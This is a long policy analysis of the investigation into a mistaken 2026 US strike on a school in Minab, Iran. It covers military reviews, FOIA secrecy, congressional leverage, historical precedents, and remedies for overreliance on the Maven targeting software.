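There are good objections to such a system. An enemy could exaggerate its losses, and outsiders might be unable to get to the site to verify them. A rich state might come to treat compensation as a fee for carelessness. Payments can also end a dispute without establishing who made the mistake. A judge in *Koohi* noted that the United States had paid the estates of the airliner's passengers while pointedly not acknowledging any wrongdoing. Crootof wants formal recognition of the harm as well as money, which would require the state to publish what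 its investigators found.

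## Why are official reviews of such strikes hard to obtain?

A mistaken strike can lead to five kinds of official review, and the Pentagon has no general duty to publish most of them. Each has a different purpose, so a family or journalist who obtains one may still not learn why the strike happened.

### What each review can reveal

Battle damage assessment is usually the quickest review. Analysts work out what a weapon hit, how badly it damaged the target and whether to strike again. This helps commanders fight, but it reveals little about why they chose the target. Analysts finished the first two of its three phases within a week of the Minab strike, Cohen reported for CNN in July in *US military hasn't conducted standard review of intelligence tied to strike*. Their work indicated that the United States was responsible.

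The remaining phase is a full intelligence review, in which analysts, usually from the DIA, examine all the satellite images and other intelligence on a site. For Minab, such a review could show when the school became recognisable and which agencies noticed. Investigators could use it as evidence, though it would not establish who was at fault.

In a civilian casualty assessment, the command that carried out the strike decides only whether it more likely than not harmed civilians, and how many. Staff compare outside reports with the military's own strike records, often without visiting the site. They can accept that a strike killed people without examining how the target was selected or, as Airwars found, what technology was used to select it.

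A command investigation is more likely to explain a human mistake. Central Command has often used the procedure in Army Regulation 15-6, under which a commander appoints an officer and sets the questions in writing. If those questions cover only the targeting staff's conduct, the officer has no reason to examine who cut the civilian-protection budget. The officer interviews witnesses, collects documents and reports the facts that the evidence supports, usually with recommendations. After a legal review, the commander can approve, change or reject the findings, or send them back for more work.

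The Pentagon's inspector general is more independent. The office can open an inquiry itself or at Congress's request, and it usually publishes an unclassified version of its report. In December 2025 it released a report finding that Defense Secretary Hegseth had broken Pentagon policy by discussing strikes on Yemen over the messaging app Signal. Michigan Public (2025) reports that the senior Republican and Democrat on the Senate Armed Services Committee had asked for that inquiry. The defense secretary can block an inquiry that touches on intelligence or operational plans, but must give Congress the reasons. No inspector general's report on the Minab strike appears to be public.

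| Review | Who orders it | What it can reveal | Who controls its release |
|---|---|---|---|
| Battle damage assessment | The command that carried out the strike | What the weapon hit | The command and the intelligence agencies |
| Civilian casualty assessment | The same command | Whether civilians were harmed, and how many | The command and the Pentagon |
| Command investigation | A commander | Who did what, and which checks failed | Usually the commander who ordered it |
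| Intelligence review | Usually the command, though the DIA has started one itself | What the agencies knew, and when | The DIA and the Pentagon |
| Inspector general's inquiry | The inspector general | Whether officials followed the rules | The inspector general, after a security check |

### The missing intelligence review

By early July nobody had asked the DIA for the full intelligence review of the Minab strike. Cohen's sources called the lack of a request unprecedented for such a noteworthy strike and said the Pentagon was "in damage control". They pointed to 2025, when the DIA reviewed US strikes on Iranian nuclear sites without waiting for a request from Central Command. CNN reported the DIA's conclusion, contrary to Trump's claim, that those strikes had not "obliterated" Iran's capabilities. The agency's director, General Jeffrey Kruse, later lost his job.

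A US official gave Cohen a different explanation, saying that the Minab inquiry was supposed to replace the intelligence review and that the two could not run at once because the case needed investigators with no connection to the agencies involved. That concern is reasonable, since the faulty record was in the DIA's own database. But one of Cohen's sources said both reviews could have run together. The official's explanation also became weaker after April, because the investigators had submitted their findings by then and the DIA still had no request three months later.

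### How the inquiry stalled

Reuters first reported on 5 March that military investigators thought US forces were probably responsible, according to Stewart and Ali. Admiral Cooper ordered the formal inquiry that month. The Pentagon said a general from outside Central Command would lead it but has not named the officer. OPB reported at the time that the inquiry would probably take months.

The officer reportedly submitted a first draft to Central Command in April. On 19 May Cooper told Congress that the investigation was "coming to an end", and called it complex because the school was on an active cruise missile base. According to Crust News, he also promised to make the findings public once it was over. In June the Associated Press reported, in a story carried by WOKV, that the report was believed to have been finished in May. Trump told reporters on 17 June that he "could have a report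 for you tomorrow".

On 13 July, 25 Democratic senators asked for the complete investigation, an unclassified version, a briefing and a plan to prevent another such strike. Their letter (Office of Senator Schiff, 2026) set a deadline of 20 July. The Pentagon told Reuters that the investigation was "ongoing". On 16 July, CNN reported on the missing intelligence review, according to The Jerusalem Post. Around then, Trump told Fox News that he didn't think there could be a conclusive report.

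Most of these statements can be true at once, though they sound contradictory. A command investigation is not final until the commander approves it, so a complete draft can sit at headquarters for months while the Pentagon truthfully calls the inquiry ongoing. An official told CNN that Central Command needed more time. That may also be true, but it is odd to need more evidence about old intelligence and not ask for the intelligence review.

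More than 70 Democratic members of Congress wrote to Hegseth on 8 October about civilian deaths in Iran and the lack of accountability for them. A week later, Bloomberg reported that Hegseth's advisers planned to hold the report on the school strike until after the midterm elections on 3 November. The timing was still undecided, according to a Chinese-language summary, 星島日報's *美國五角大樓擬將伊朗學校致命空襲調查報告推遲至中期選舉後* (2026). It also quotes Mark Esper, a defense secretary in Trump's first term, who said the United States should admit and correct its mistakes.

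The Pentagon does not appear to have released the report as of 5 December, 280 days after the strike, even though the elections have passed. The elections therefore can't be the only obstacle, unless officials need more time to prepare a public version.

### Which reasons for secrecy does the law accept?

Anyone can ask a federal agency for its records under the Freedom of Information Act (FOIA). The agency is supposed to decide within 20 working days, but complicated requests often take years. It can withhold material under nine exemptions, and for most of them it must expect that release would cause harm. It must release the rest of a document if it can reasonably separate it from the exempt material. If the agency refuses, the requester can appeal and then sue, and a judge can read the document in private.

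Six of the exemptions could apply to an investigation of an AI-assisted strike.

| Exemption | What it protects | Example in a targeting inquiry |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Properly classified information | How sharp a satellite's images are |
| 3 | Information that another law keeps secret | Names of people serving in sensitive units |
| 4 | Companies' confidential business information | Unpublished details of Maven's design |
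| 5 | Internal deliberations and legal advice | Draft findings |
| 6 | Personal privacy | Medical and personnel files |
| 7 | Some law enforcement records | Evidence in an open criminal case |

Classification is the most powerful obstacle, because judges rarely overrule the military on what would harm national security. An NBC News report, reprinted in Reader Supported News' *Pentagon*, warned in June that classifying the investigation would greatly restrict access to it. Roth's *Four Months After the Horrific Iran School Bombing, Fears Grow* describes critics who expected the Pentagon to bury the findings by classifying them.

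Some of the file probably deserves protection, including intelligence sources and details of how crews plan Tomahawk routes. But the 2009 executive order on classification forbids classifying information to hide errors or prevent embarrassment. The Pentagon could disclose the age of the school's record, and whether anyone compared it with a newer image, without revealing what its satellites can do. Commercial images have already shown how the site changed.

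The exemption for deliberations is meant to let officials give frank advice. It generally covers opinions and recommendations more than facts, and it does not cover a final decision, so an agency has a reason to leave a document unfinished. In *U.S. Fish and Wildlife Service v. Sierra Club* (2021), the Supreme Court held that a draft does not become final merely because nothing follows it. If Cooper never approves the Minab findings, government lawyers could argue that the April version is still a draft. Even then, a judge could order the release of facts that do not expose the deliberations.

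Possible disciplinary cases are a better reason for a short delay, because publicity could influence witnesses, and remarks by senior officers about someone's guilt could undermine a court-martial. But this reason applies only until the cases end, and the Pentagon has not announced any over Minab. The Pentagon could also publish an account of the database error without naming anyone.

Of the grounds for withholding records, contractors' confidentiality is the most specific to AI. In *Food Marketing Institute v. Argus Leader Media* (2019), the Supreme Court held that companies no longer need to show that disclosure would cause substantial competitive harm. Information can be withheld if its owner keeps it private and gave it to the government under an assurance of privacy. Palantir could probably use this ruling to protect its code and some design documents. It would have a weaker claim over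 records of an officer's decision to approve a target or the warnings the officer saw, because those records describe the military's conduct.

### Delay by the command and the Pentagon

The Freedom of Information Act has no exemption for cases where a command wants to control an inquiry into itself or an official wants to avoid bad news before an election. Either motive can still delay release, because a requester has to go to court to challenge the delay.

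Central Command's role weakens the claim that the Minab inquiry is independent. An outside general collected the evidence, but Cooper ordered the inquiry and Central Command has held the findings since April. Cohen reports that the command "locked down" what staff had said in interviews and let only a handful of officers see it. Keeping witnesses from reading each other's statements is sensible, but a short warning about stale records could have helped commanders who were still attacking Iran without revealing who said what.

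Cohen's sources also describe officials using classification powers to restrict even basic planning information that the services previously shared. The sources may have resented losing access, but their account fits how Central Command handled the interviews, which it kept from colleagues with security clearances as well as from the public.

The best evidence of a political motive is Bloomberg's October report of a plan to publish the review after the election, because an election has no bearing on whether military information is safe to release. The report relies on people familiar with the plan, and Hegseth does not appear to have explained the timing publicly. The earlier anger over the DIA's nuclear assessment gives officials another reason to be cautious, because that assessment was accurate and still embarrassed the White House.

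The Iranian government's politicisation of the attack has also complicated independent reporting, according to an Associated Press story carried by The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026). Outsiders therefore can't easily make up for American secrecy by investigating in Minab, which makes the missing report more important.

### What Congress can force the Pentagon to do

Agencies cannot use FOIA's exemptions to withhold records from Congress, and members have security clearance. In a similar dispute over video of US strikes on alleged drug boats, a PBS correspondent reported that the Pentagon was choosing whether to show members the footage and that classification was not the obstacle.

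A letter like the one of 13 July has no legal force, however many senators sign it. Committees can issue subpoenas, but they normally need the majority party's support. The majority also controls hearings and can demand a private briefing, which might inform Congress but not the public.

Congress has more leverage through its control of funding. In June the Senate Armed Services Committee voted 18 to 9 for a defence bill that would withhold three-quarters of Hegseth's travel budget until the committee receives the Minab investigation. The bill also demands investigations of three strikes in Yemen in 2025 (Federal Times, 2026). The committee wants the Minab report unredacted, with all its supporting documents (The Washington Times, 2026). Bloomberg Government's *Senators Seek to Pressure Hegseth on Iran Girls’ School Strike* (2026) describes the threat as a sign of frustration in both parties.

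Congress has tried this before. The previous year's defence act withheld part of Hegseth's travel money until the committees received the unedited boat-strike videos, and The Washington Times (2025) reported that he was due to provide a video in December. But Hegseth showed the footage only to committee members and refused to publish it. The 2027 bill includes another request for unedited videos. Even if this kind of pressure gets a report to a committee, the families may not see it.

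A clause from Representative Sara Jacobs in the House bill instead requires the Pentagon to submit the Minab report within 30 days of completing it, according to 星島日報. The House Armed Services Committee Democrats list this requirement among the provisions they secured in committee. The House passed the bill 216 to 212 on 22 July (FOX 9, *House narrowly passes $1.15 trillion defense bill*, 2026).

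The Senate's version would be harder to evade because it would withhold the money from Hegseth's office until the documents arrived. Under the House clause, the 30 days would not begin while the Pentagon still called the investigation ongoing.

Neither clause appears to be law yet. The Senate Appropriations Committee's November budget summary, *Defense, 2027*, still refers to the defence act by its Senate bill number. Bills that have not become law lapse when the current Congress ends on 3 January 2027.

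Congress also gets an annual report on civilians killed in US operations. CBS News' *U.S. military operations killed 153 civilians last year, Pentagon says* (2026) gives the total the Pentagon acknowledged for 2025. More than 140 of those deaths appear to have occurred in the two Yemen strikes that Airwars examined, so acknowledging a couple of strikes can determine most of the annual figure.

The annual total leaves out the boat strikes. By mid-June 2026 the military had disclosed at least 191 deaths in those strikes, some of them in 2026. It describes the people it killed as smugglers, so the annual total depends partly on whom the Pentagon considers a civilian.

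The law that created the report set an annual deadline of 1 May for reporting the previous year's deaths. If the requirement remains in force, the Pentagon should have to account for Minab by May 2027. An entry with a date, a place and a death toll would amount to an official admission, but it would not explain the old label or anyone's reliance on Maven. The Pentagon might also list the case as still under review.

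### How other militaries and commands published their findings

The Kunduz hospital attack is the closest precedent for Minab, because in both cases a commander appointed a general from outside the command to investigate. Three days after the attack, the US commander in Afghanistan told the Senate that his forces had hit the hospital by mistake. Seven weeks later he summarized the findings for the press. Central Command published a redacted version of the investigation on 29 April 2016, the same day it announced the disciplinary measures.

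That version hid names and classified details but still let outsiders follow each failed check. The investigators had gathered more than 3,000 pages of evidence in a war zone, so a file's size and sensitivity need not prevent publication within seven months. Doctors Without Borders still objected to the US military investigating itself and called for an independent international inquiry, which never took place.

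After the Kabul drone strike in 2021, officials admitted the mistake sooner but published less. General Mark Milley, then the most senior US officer, called the strike "righteous" three days later. Central Command admitted the error after 19 days, by which time journalists had identified the driver as an aid worker. The Air Force's inspector general, who was outside the chain of command, presented his conclusions to the press 66 days after the strike but kept the report classified.

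The New York Times then sued under FOIA, and in January 2023, 16 months after the strike, it obtained 66 partly redacted pages from Central Command's investigation. They showed that analysts had reported possible civilian casualties within minutes, and that within three hours officials had concluded that at least three children were dead. The summary had given the public a much less complete account of what the military knew and when.

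FOIA requests can also reveal patterns that no single case would show. After years of requests and lawsuits, the Times had earlier obtained more than 1,300 civilian casualty assessments from the air war in Iraq and Syria. None included a finding of wrongdoing or disciplinary action. The military never released its second review of the Barisha attack, however.

| Strike | First clear official admission | Most detailed official account made public |
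|---|---|---|
| Kunduz, October 2015 | 3 days | Redacted investigation, after 209 days |
| Kabul, August 2021 | 19 days | Redacted extracts, after 495 days |
| Hawija, June 2015 | More than 4 years | Independent commission's report, after more than 9 years |
| Minab, February 2026 | None after 280 days | None after 280 days |

In June 2015 Dutch aircraft bombed an Islamic State bomb factory in the Iraqi town of Hawija, and the explosives inside destroyed much of the neighbourhood. At least 70 people died, many of them civilians. The Dutch government publicly accepted responsibility only in November 2019, after the broadcaster NOS and the newspaper NRC had reported that the Netherlands had carried out the strike.

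The defence ministry then asked Winnie Sorgdrager, a former justice minister, to lead a commission, which reported in January 2025. It examined the planning of the attack and the role of ministers. It concluded that the government had given parliament incorrect and incomplete information, a matter that a typical command investigation would have no reason to examine. It also found that the Dutch had relied heavily on American intelligence and had little ability to check it.

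The inquiry was still slow despite being independent, and the commission depended on the ministry's records. The ministry had believed that footage of the strike no longer existed, but in March 2025, two months after the commission reported, it announced that it had found some. An independent investigator can therefore miss important evidence even when nobody hides it.

### What software logs could show

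AI-assisted targeting creates more evidence that can be lost, but that evidence can also be better. A software platform can record which file someone opened, what appeared on the screen, how long it stayed there and who approved the result, whereas an analyst's glance at a paper map leaves no trace.

Such logs could help resolve a conflict between two accounts of the Minab strike. In July, Cohen reported that senior commanders had bypassed warnings in military databases that intelligence on possible targets in Iran was badly out of date. Two of Cohen's sources said the commanders did so for "expediency" and that this contributed directly to the attack on the school. In September, Bloomberg reported that staff had expected a warning from Maven but never got one.

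Both accounts could be right. The databases may have contained warnings that Maven did not display to its users. Or commanders may have known that many records were old, while the staff who handled this target did not. One account could also be wrong, since both come from anonymous sources describing unpublished material.

Whether commanders saw a warning affects who deserves the blame. If they saw one and approved the targets anyway, the main failure was a decision to accept a known risk. Overreliance on software would then explain less of the failure, and the claim that someone was reckless would be stronger. If the warning never reached them, investigators should look harder at the connection between the databases and Maven, and at whoever tested it.

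To settle the matter, investigators would need several records from before the strike:

- the building's database entry, with its date and any warnings
- the version of Maven in use and the data it had imported
- each search or question that staff entered, and the results
- any alert that appeared, and who dismissed it
- the images and documents that reviewers opened
- the name of each person who approved the target, and the time

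Storage is not a serious obstacle to keeping most of this. If each of 1,000 target packages produced 500 log entries of one kilobyte each, the whole set would take up about 500 megabytes, less than many films. Images need far more space, but a log can point to a stored image without copying it.

Palantir advertises audit logs as a feature of its platforms, and the Pentagon's 2020 AI principles call for systems with "auditable" methods and data sources, so Maven probably recorded at least some of what its users did. But neither Palantir nor the Pentagon has published which actions Central Command's version logged on 28 February, or how long the command keeps the logs. Central Command could not say whether one death in February 2024 came from the strikes that Maven had supported, which suggests that it can't easily connect its software records to its casualty records.

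Investigators need more detailed logs for a language model than for an ordinary database, because a model can give different answers to the same question and its answer depends on the documents the software supplies with the question. They would need the exact wording of the question, those documents, the model's version and the complete answer. Asking the question again would prove little, because the Pentagon has reportedly replaced the model and Palantir has changed Maven since the strike.

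Even a perfect log can show that a record's date was on the screen for eight seconds, but not whether the officer noticed it or whether anyone believed Maven had checked the record. To establish what people believed, investigators would need interviews and training materials, but people's memories of what they checked are unreliable.

Storing the logs does not guarantee access to them. Central Command can presumably see its own logs, and the outside general could have requested them. An inspector general or a congressional committee could also demand them. Anthropic has said it does not know how the military used Claude in Iran, so it may have no copy. Outsiders could request the logs under FOIA, which covers records that a contractor manages for an agency, but the government would probably invoke the exemptions for classified and confidential business information. If families sued for the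 logs, the government would probably invoke the state secrets privilege.

If the Pentagon releases only the report's conclusions, outsiders will have to trust its account of the software. A redacted log could let them check the important parts. Even without names, coordinates or intelligence sources, it could show that the building's record was years old, whether a warning appeared, and how many minutes passed before someone approved the target.

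## What would reduce overreliance, and what has been adopted?

Before a strike, a reviewer's screen could show much of what a log could show afterward, such as the age of a building's record. That would address one failure reported at Minab, an old label that looked current. It would help less where reviewers all relied on the same label, or where staff expected a warning that Maven may not have been built to give.

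### Better records

Targeting systems should show when someone last confirmed what a building was used for, and what evidence they used. Staff reportedly reviewed the Minab building several times without correcting its entry, so a date that reset with each review would have made the record look up to date. Maven's map already outlines potential targets in yellow and protected sites in blue, so a third colour could mark buildings whose function nobody has confirmed recently.

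But a date or a colour may not be enough. CNN's sources said senior commanders bypassed database warnings about old intelligence, and in Skitka's experiments, adding the word "Verify" to the computer's instructions made no difference. People will soon learn to click past a warning if a third of all targets carry one.

The Pentagon's 2015 instruction set an age limit for the imagery behind a civilian harm estimate, but the images used for Minab were reportedly far older than that. If a similar limit still applied, the problem was enforcement. Software could enforce the limit with a block that staff can't easily overlook. It could refuse to send a target package for approval until someone added a recent image, and record the name and reasons of any officer who overrode the block.

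A recent image does little good if the viewer checks only that the building is still standing. Staff could reportedly request an image comparison, but it would be more useful if it ran automatically on every fixed target, because nobody would have to suspect a problem first. If 10 of 1,000 records were out of date, and the software flagged 95 percent of those and 5 percent of the rest, it would flag about 59 buildings. At half an hour per building, 20 people working separately could examine them all in about an hour and a half. The software would still miss an average of one out-of-date record in every two campaigns of this size.

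Linking analysts' notes to the target database would most directly address the reported failure, provided that a note contradicting a building's code suspends the target. Such links may be hard to build. Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco studied how decision support could help with ammunition resupply and planning air sorties, and found that getting the data was a bigger obstacle than writing the software. Much of the data was in slides and spreadsheets that individual units kept. Intelligence notes may be better organized, but different classification levels can keep them separate.

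### Better judgements

A second reviewer is most useful when working from different evidence. One way is to give the reviewer the coordinates, recent images and a public map, but not the military label, and ask what the building is.

An experiment on fingerprint examiners suggests why hiding the label matters. Itiel Dror, David Charlton and Ailsa Péron (2006) showed five examiners pairs of prints that each had judged to be a match years earlier, but told them the prints came from a well-known FBI misidentification. Four of the five changed their conclusions. The sample was tiny, but the result shows that what experts are told about an image can change how they read it. However, a reviewer without the intelligence file may mistake a disguised command post for an ordinary office, so a disagreement should lead to further checks and not automatically cancel the strike.

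Another remedy is to have users commit to a judgement before they see the machine's. Zana Buçinca, Maja Malaya and Krzysztof Gajos tested this in *To Trust or to Think* (2021), an experiment in which 199 people chose lower-carbohydrate ingredients for meals. Some had to answer before seeing an AI's suggestion, some had to wait 30 seconds for it, and some saw it only if they asked. Together, these three groups accepted wrong suggestions significantly less often than people who saw the suggestion and an explanation straight away. However, participants rated the most effective designs worst, so busy staff might look for ways around them. Waiting 30 seconds on each of 1,000 targets would add only 8.3 person-hours, a small delay for a list planned in advance.

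The loss of accuracy may be more serious. In *Who Goes First?* (2022), Riccardo Fogliato and colleagues had 19 veterinary radiologists read X-rays with an AI's help. Those who recorded a provisional answer first were less likely to agree with the AI, whether it was right or wrong. In targeting, the same effect could lead an analyst to dismiss a correct warning that a building is a school. Answering first doesn't eliminate deference either, since some participants in the aircraft experiments did so and still switched to a wrong answer.

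These experiments gave people a suggestion to accept or reject, so they provide little evidence about how people respond when a warning is missing. Training with planted errors is better suited to that problem. Jeremy Wolfe, Todd Horowitz and Naomi Kenner (2005) asked volunteers to search cluttered images for particular objects. The volunteers missed 7 percent of the objects when half the images contained one, but 30 percent when only 1 percent of the images did. Stale records are probably rare too, so reviewers are likely to get worse at spotting them.

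People also learn what their software can't do from planted errors. J. Elin Bahner, Anke-Dorothea Hüper and Dietrich Manzey (2008) had 24 people run a simulated control system with an automated aid that diagnosed faults. Those who had seen the aid fail during training later checked its advice more thoroughly than those who had only heard that it might fail, though some complacency remained.

A command could do the same by mixing outdated records into a practice target list. It would have to keep them out of the live list, where a planted error could get someone killed. The exercise would also measure the share of outdated records that reviewers catch, a figure nobody has published for Central Command. Adding 50 outdated records to a practice list of 1,000 would mean 5 percent more work. If reviewers caught 45 of them, the command could be fairly confident that the true rate was between 78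 and 97 percent.

A cap on targets per reviewer would protect the time that all these checks need. Suppose each target requires two separate 15-minute reviews. Twenty people working a 12-hour shift could clear 480 targets, and clearing 1,000 would take 42 people. Under the cap, a commander without enough reviewers would have to find more, start reviews earlier or strike fewer targets. The evidence for a cap is the weakest of any remedy here. No published experiment appears to show how many targets one person can review well, and a reviewer can spend 15 minutes on a file without opening a new image.

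### Testing, staff and ownership

Someone has to find out what Maven checks before commanders can tell their staff. A tester could load the platform with records known to be wrong, give a team a realistic workload, and count how many errors the software flags and how many the team catches. In War on the Rocks, Kane and Chaudhry propose similar tests, including independent experiments that measure how closely operators scrutinise AI output at wartime speed and other tests repeated for every new version of a model.

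By their account, the Pentagon has lost much of its capacity to run such tests. The Director of Operational Test and Evaluation heads the office that independently checks whether weapons work in realistic conditions. In May 2025 Hegseth ordered its staff cut roughly in half within seven days. The stated aims were to remove redundant work and save $300 million. Stimson Center's *Gutting Military Testing Office May Be the Deadliest Move Yet* puts the remaining staff at 30 civilians and 15 service members, with no contractor support. The office has since dropped nearly 100 programmes from its oversight list.

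A second office, for responsible AI, began to build clearer testing processes in spring 2026 but then lost staff to a buyout programme and a return-to-office order. The Pentagon's January strategy requires the department to adopt the most advanced models within 30 days of their release. Kane and Chaudhry say the department relies largely on benchmarks supplied by software vendors.

William LaPlante, a former head of Pentagon acquisition, stressed the testing office's influence in Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Cut to DOD’s Test Enterprise Alarms Critics, Fearing Loss of ‘Honest Broker’*. Because reporters and members of Congress read its annual report, the office has the power to get problems fixed, which the services' own testers may lack. In the magazine's *Military AI Will Mean Overhauling Test as Well as Tactics*, the Pentagon's first AI chief suggested that specially qualified people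 in each unit could test updates, because a central facility would be too slow in wartime. That might suit frequent updates, but those testers would answer to a commander who wants to use the software.

The testing cuts are better documented than their connection to the Minab strike. No public evidence shows that a fully staffed office would have examined how Maven handles old records. Kane and Chaudhry themselves attribute the strike to outdated intelligence and disconnected databases rather than a discrete AI error, though they wrote a month before Bloomberg reported the overreliance finding.

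Restoring the civilian-protection staff would add people whose job is to ask who lives or studies near a target. The Pentagon does not appear to have refilled the posts it cut.

A named owner for data quality would have a duty to correct entries that reviewers leave unchanged. Kane and Chaudhry want a single leader, with a budget, to be responsible for data, staffing, computing and evaluation. Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco note that in January Hegseth gave the chief digital and AI office authority over access to data. But access to data does not make it accurate, and wider access to a wrong record can make matters worse.

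Each record also needs an owner at a lower level who is responsible for confirming it by a set date. If a region had 10,000 fixed sites and each took 15 minutes a year to check, the work would take 2,500 hours, less than two full-time jobs. Harder cases would take longer, but even ten times as much work would cost little compared with a campaign.

### What has been adopted

The known changes are recent and hard to assess. Central Command has reportedly tightened its procedures and made more use of AI to verify intelligence, and Palantir has added functions to Maven that re-examine the intelligence behind a target. Neither has published figures on how many bad records these checks catch or miss.

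Palantir could make its Collateral Concern Check safer by requiring users to search at least one source besides the no-strike list. The company has political as well as commercial reasons to promote such tools. TIME links Palantir's new emphasis on civilian protection to the challenge the company faces in a divided Washington.

In July, 25 senators demanded a plan setting out the specific corrective actions the Pentagon would take, in a letter published by the Office of Senator Schiff. They also questioned whether the department had enough targeting staff, training and technical safeguards for a large campaign. The Pentagon does not appear to have published a plan.

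On 16 September, three days before Bloomberg reported the overreliance finding, Congress's Tom Lantos Human Rights Commission held a hearing on military AI. The hearing notice, *Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain* (2026), lists witnesses from Amnesty International USA, Human Rights Watch, the Carnegie Endowment, the Institute for Innovative Governance and a university ethics centre, but nobody from the Pentagon or Palantir who could explain what Maven's users see. Oliverio (2026) reports in *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn* that witnesses warned human approval may not be enough to keep AI-enabled decisions under control. Their warning fits the experiments on automation bias. The commission cannot write legislation, so the hearing could only put pressure on others.

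The main legislative attempt is the defence authorisation bill for 2027. According to Liang, the Senate committee's version would require AI systems to record the data and logic behind target selection, give operators enough information to monitor them, and let people intervene. It would also create a central repository of failures and near misses. Other commands could then learn from a case such as a stale record caught an hour before a strike. But the bill assigns much of the testing to the office that Hegseth cut, and the Pentagon's latest budget request would reduce that office's funding by two-thirds.

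The House Armed Services Committee drafted a programme for reporting and fixing AI incidents and vulnerabilities. Its bill would also extend Directive 3000.09, the policy on autonomous weapons, to mission planning and target selection. Bryan Clark of the Hudson Institute calls this extension a "big change" in Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Congress Wants Controls on How AI is Used for Targeting and Planning*. It would bring software like Maven under rules written for weapons, including the requirement to show operators what a system will do.

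Neither proposal is known to set a maximum age for target records or require a check against a second source. In *Civilian Protection in the Age of Military AI*, Wilbanks and Chappell (2026) likewise found in July that important gaps remained in what Congress was considering. The Senate version also urges the Pentagon to "maximize uses" of AI and autonomous weapons, and Breaking Defense (2026) reports that it would promote AI agents across the department "at scale and speed".

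The bill has stalled over other matters. A Senate vote to take it up failed 50 to 46 on 14 July, short of the 60 votes needed, according to the Congressional Research Service's *FY2027 NDAA* (2026). Democrats objected to the Iran war, according to Lee's *House Passes $1.15 Trillion Defense Spending Bill* (2026), and the House attached a disputed voting measure to its own version. In mid-October, Cooper and Burke's *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate 2027 National Defense Authorization* (2026) still compared a bill passed by the House with one passed only by a Senate committee. A week later, the Center for American Progress's *Congress Should Put Commonsense Guardrails on Military Use of AI* urged Congress to strengthen the text.

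The bill does not appear to have become law by 5 December, 65 days into the fiscal year. These acts have become law an average of 45 days into the year since the 1970s, but the last two passed in mid to late December, so the delay alone does not mean this one will fail.

Even a new law may change little. According to the Institute for Law & AI, the 2026 act already called for a framework to assess AI models, a steering committee and sandboxes for trying out AI. Kane and Chaudhry report that the Pentagon missed the act's deadlines for a testing sandbox, an evaluation team and a governance subcommittee. On 2 November, in *Questions for Congress*, Hathaway, Pushkin and Strawn (2026) were still proposing what lawmakers should ask defence officials about AI targeting and protections for civilians.

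### Would slower targeting cost lives?

The military's main objection is that delay is dangerous too. Admiral Cooper has praised AI for turning work that took "hours and sometimes even days into seconds". An enemy launcher can move or fire while an analyst checks a record, and a military that needs days to plan may lose to one that needs minutes. The objection is serious because aircrews and ground troops bear much of that risk.

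The answer depends on what the enemy could do during the delay. The invented numbers below compare a half-hour check on a fixed building with the same check on a launcher that may be about to fire.

| | Fixed building | Launcher |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of an enemy attack because of the delay | 0.1% | 20% |
| Deaths in that attack | 5 | 5 |
| Expected deaths from waiting | 0.005 | 1 |
| Chance that the check prevents a mistaken strike | 0.1% | 1% |
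| Deaths in a mistaken strike | 20 | 10 |
| Expected deaths avoided by checking | 0.02 | 0.1 |

On these figures, the check prevents four times as many deaths as it causes when the target is the building. When the target is the launcher, it causes ten times as many as it prevents, and it would still cause more than it prevented even if it were several times more likely to catch a mistake.

The objection is weak for deliberate targets. Staff can check a fixed building weeks before a war, when a delay does no military harm. During a war, they need to hold back only the doubtful targets. In the image-comparison example, that was 59 of 1,000, so strikes on the other 94 percent could go ahead on schedule. Commanders might still want to hit some of the 59 at once, such as an air defence site that threatens their pilots. An override would let them do so and leave a record of who took the risk.

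The objection to a cap is harder to answer for targets that staff add late in a long campaign. Once US forces had struck the targets they had prepared before the war, every new one would have needed checks while the fighting continued. A cap could then reduce the number of strikes, which is a real military disadvantage. But a commander who doesn't have enough staff for the checks should at least decide openly which targets are worth the extra risk, instead of letting reviewers skip steps without saying so.

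The objection is often right for urgent targets. A Patriot crew under attack can't wait for a second analyst. Efforts to reduce overreliance have to come earlier, through accurate maps of protected sites, training with planted errors and tests of how often the software is wrong. An automatic search for nearby schools takes seconds and can run while a person decides. But a target should count as urgent only when the threat can't wait, not because the schedule is tight. Houston Cantwell, an F-16 pilot, judged that he could wait even with a convoy under fire in Afghanistan.

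Testing can also add speed, which the argument about military advantage leaves out. Kane and Chaudhry, who want the Pentagon to adopt AI faster, argue that commanders field only systems that have passed tests they trust, and that operators bypass systems they distrust. They don't measure either effect. But staff who understood a platform's limits could check only the records the software can't, which would be faster than distrusting everything it shows them.
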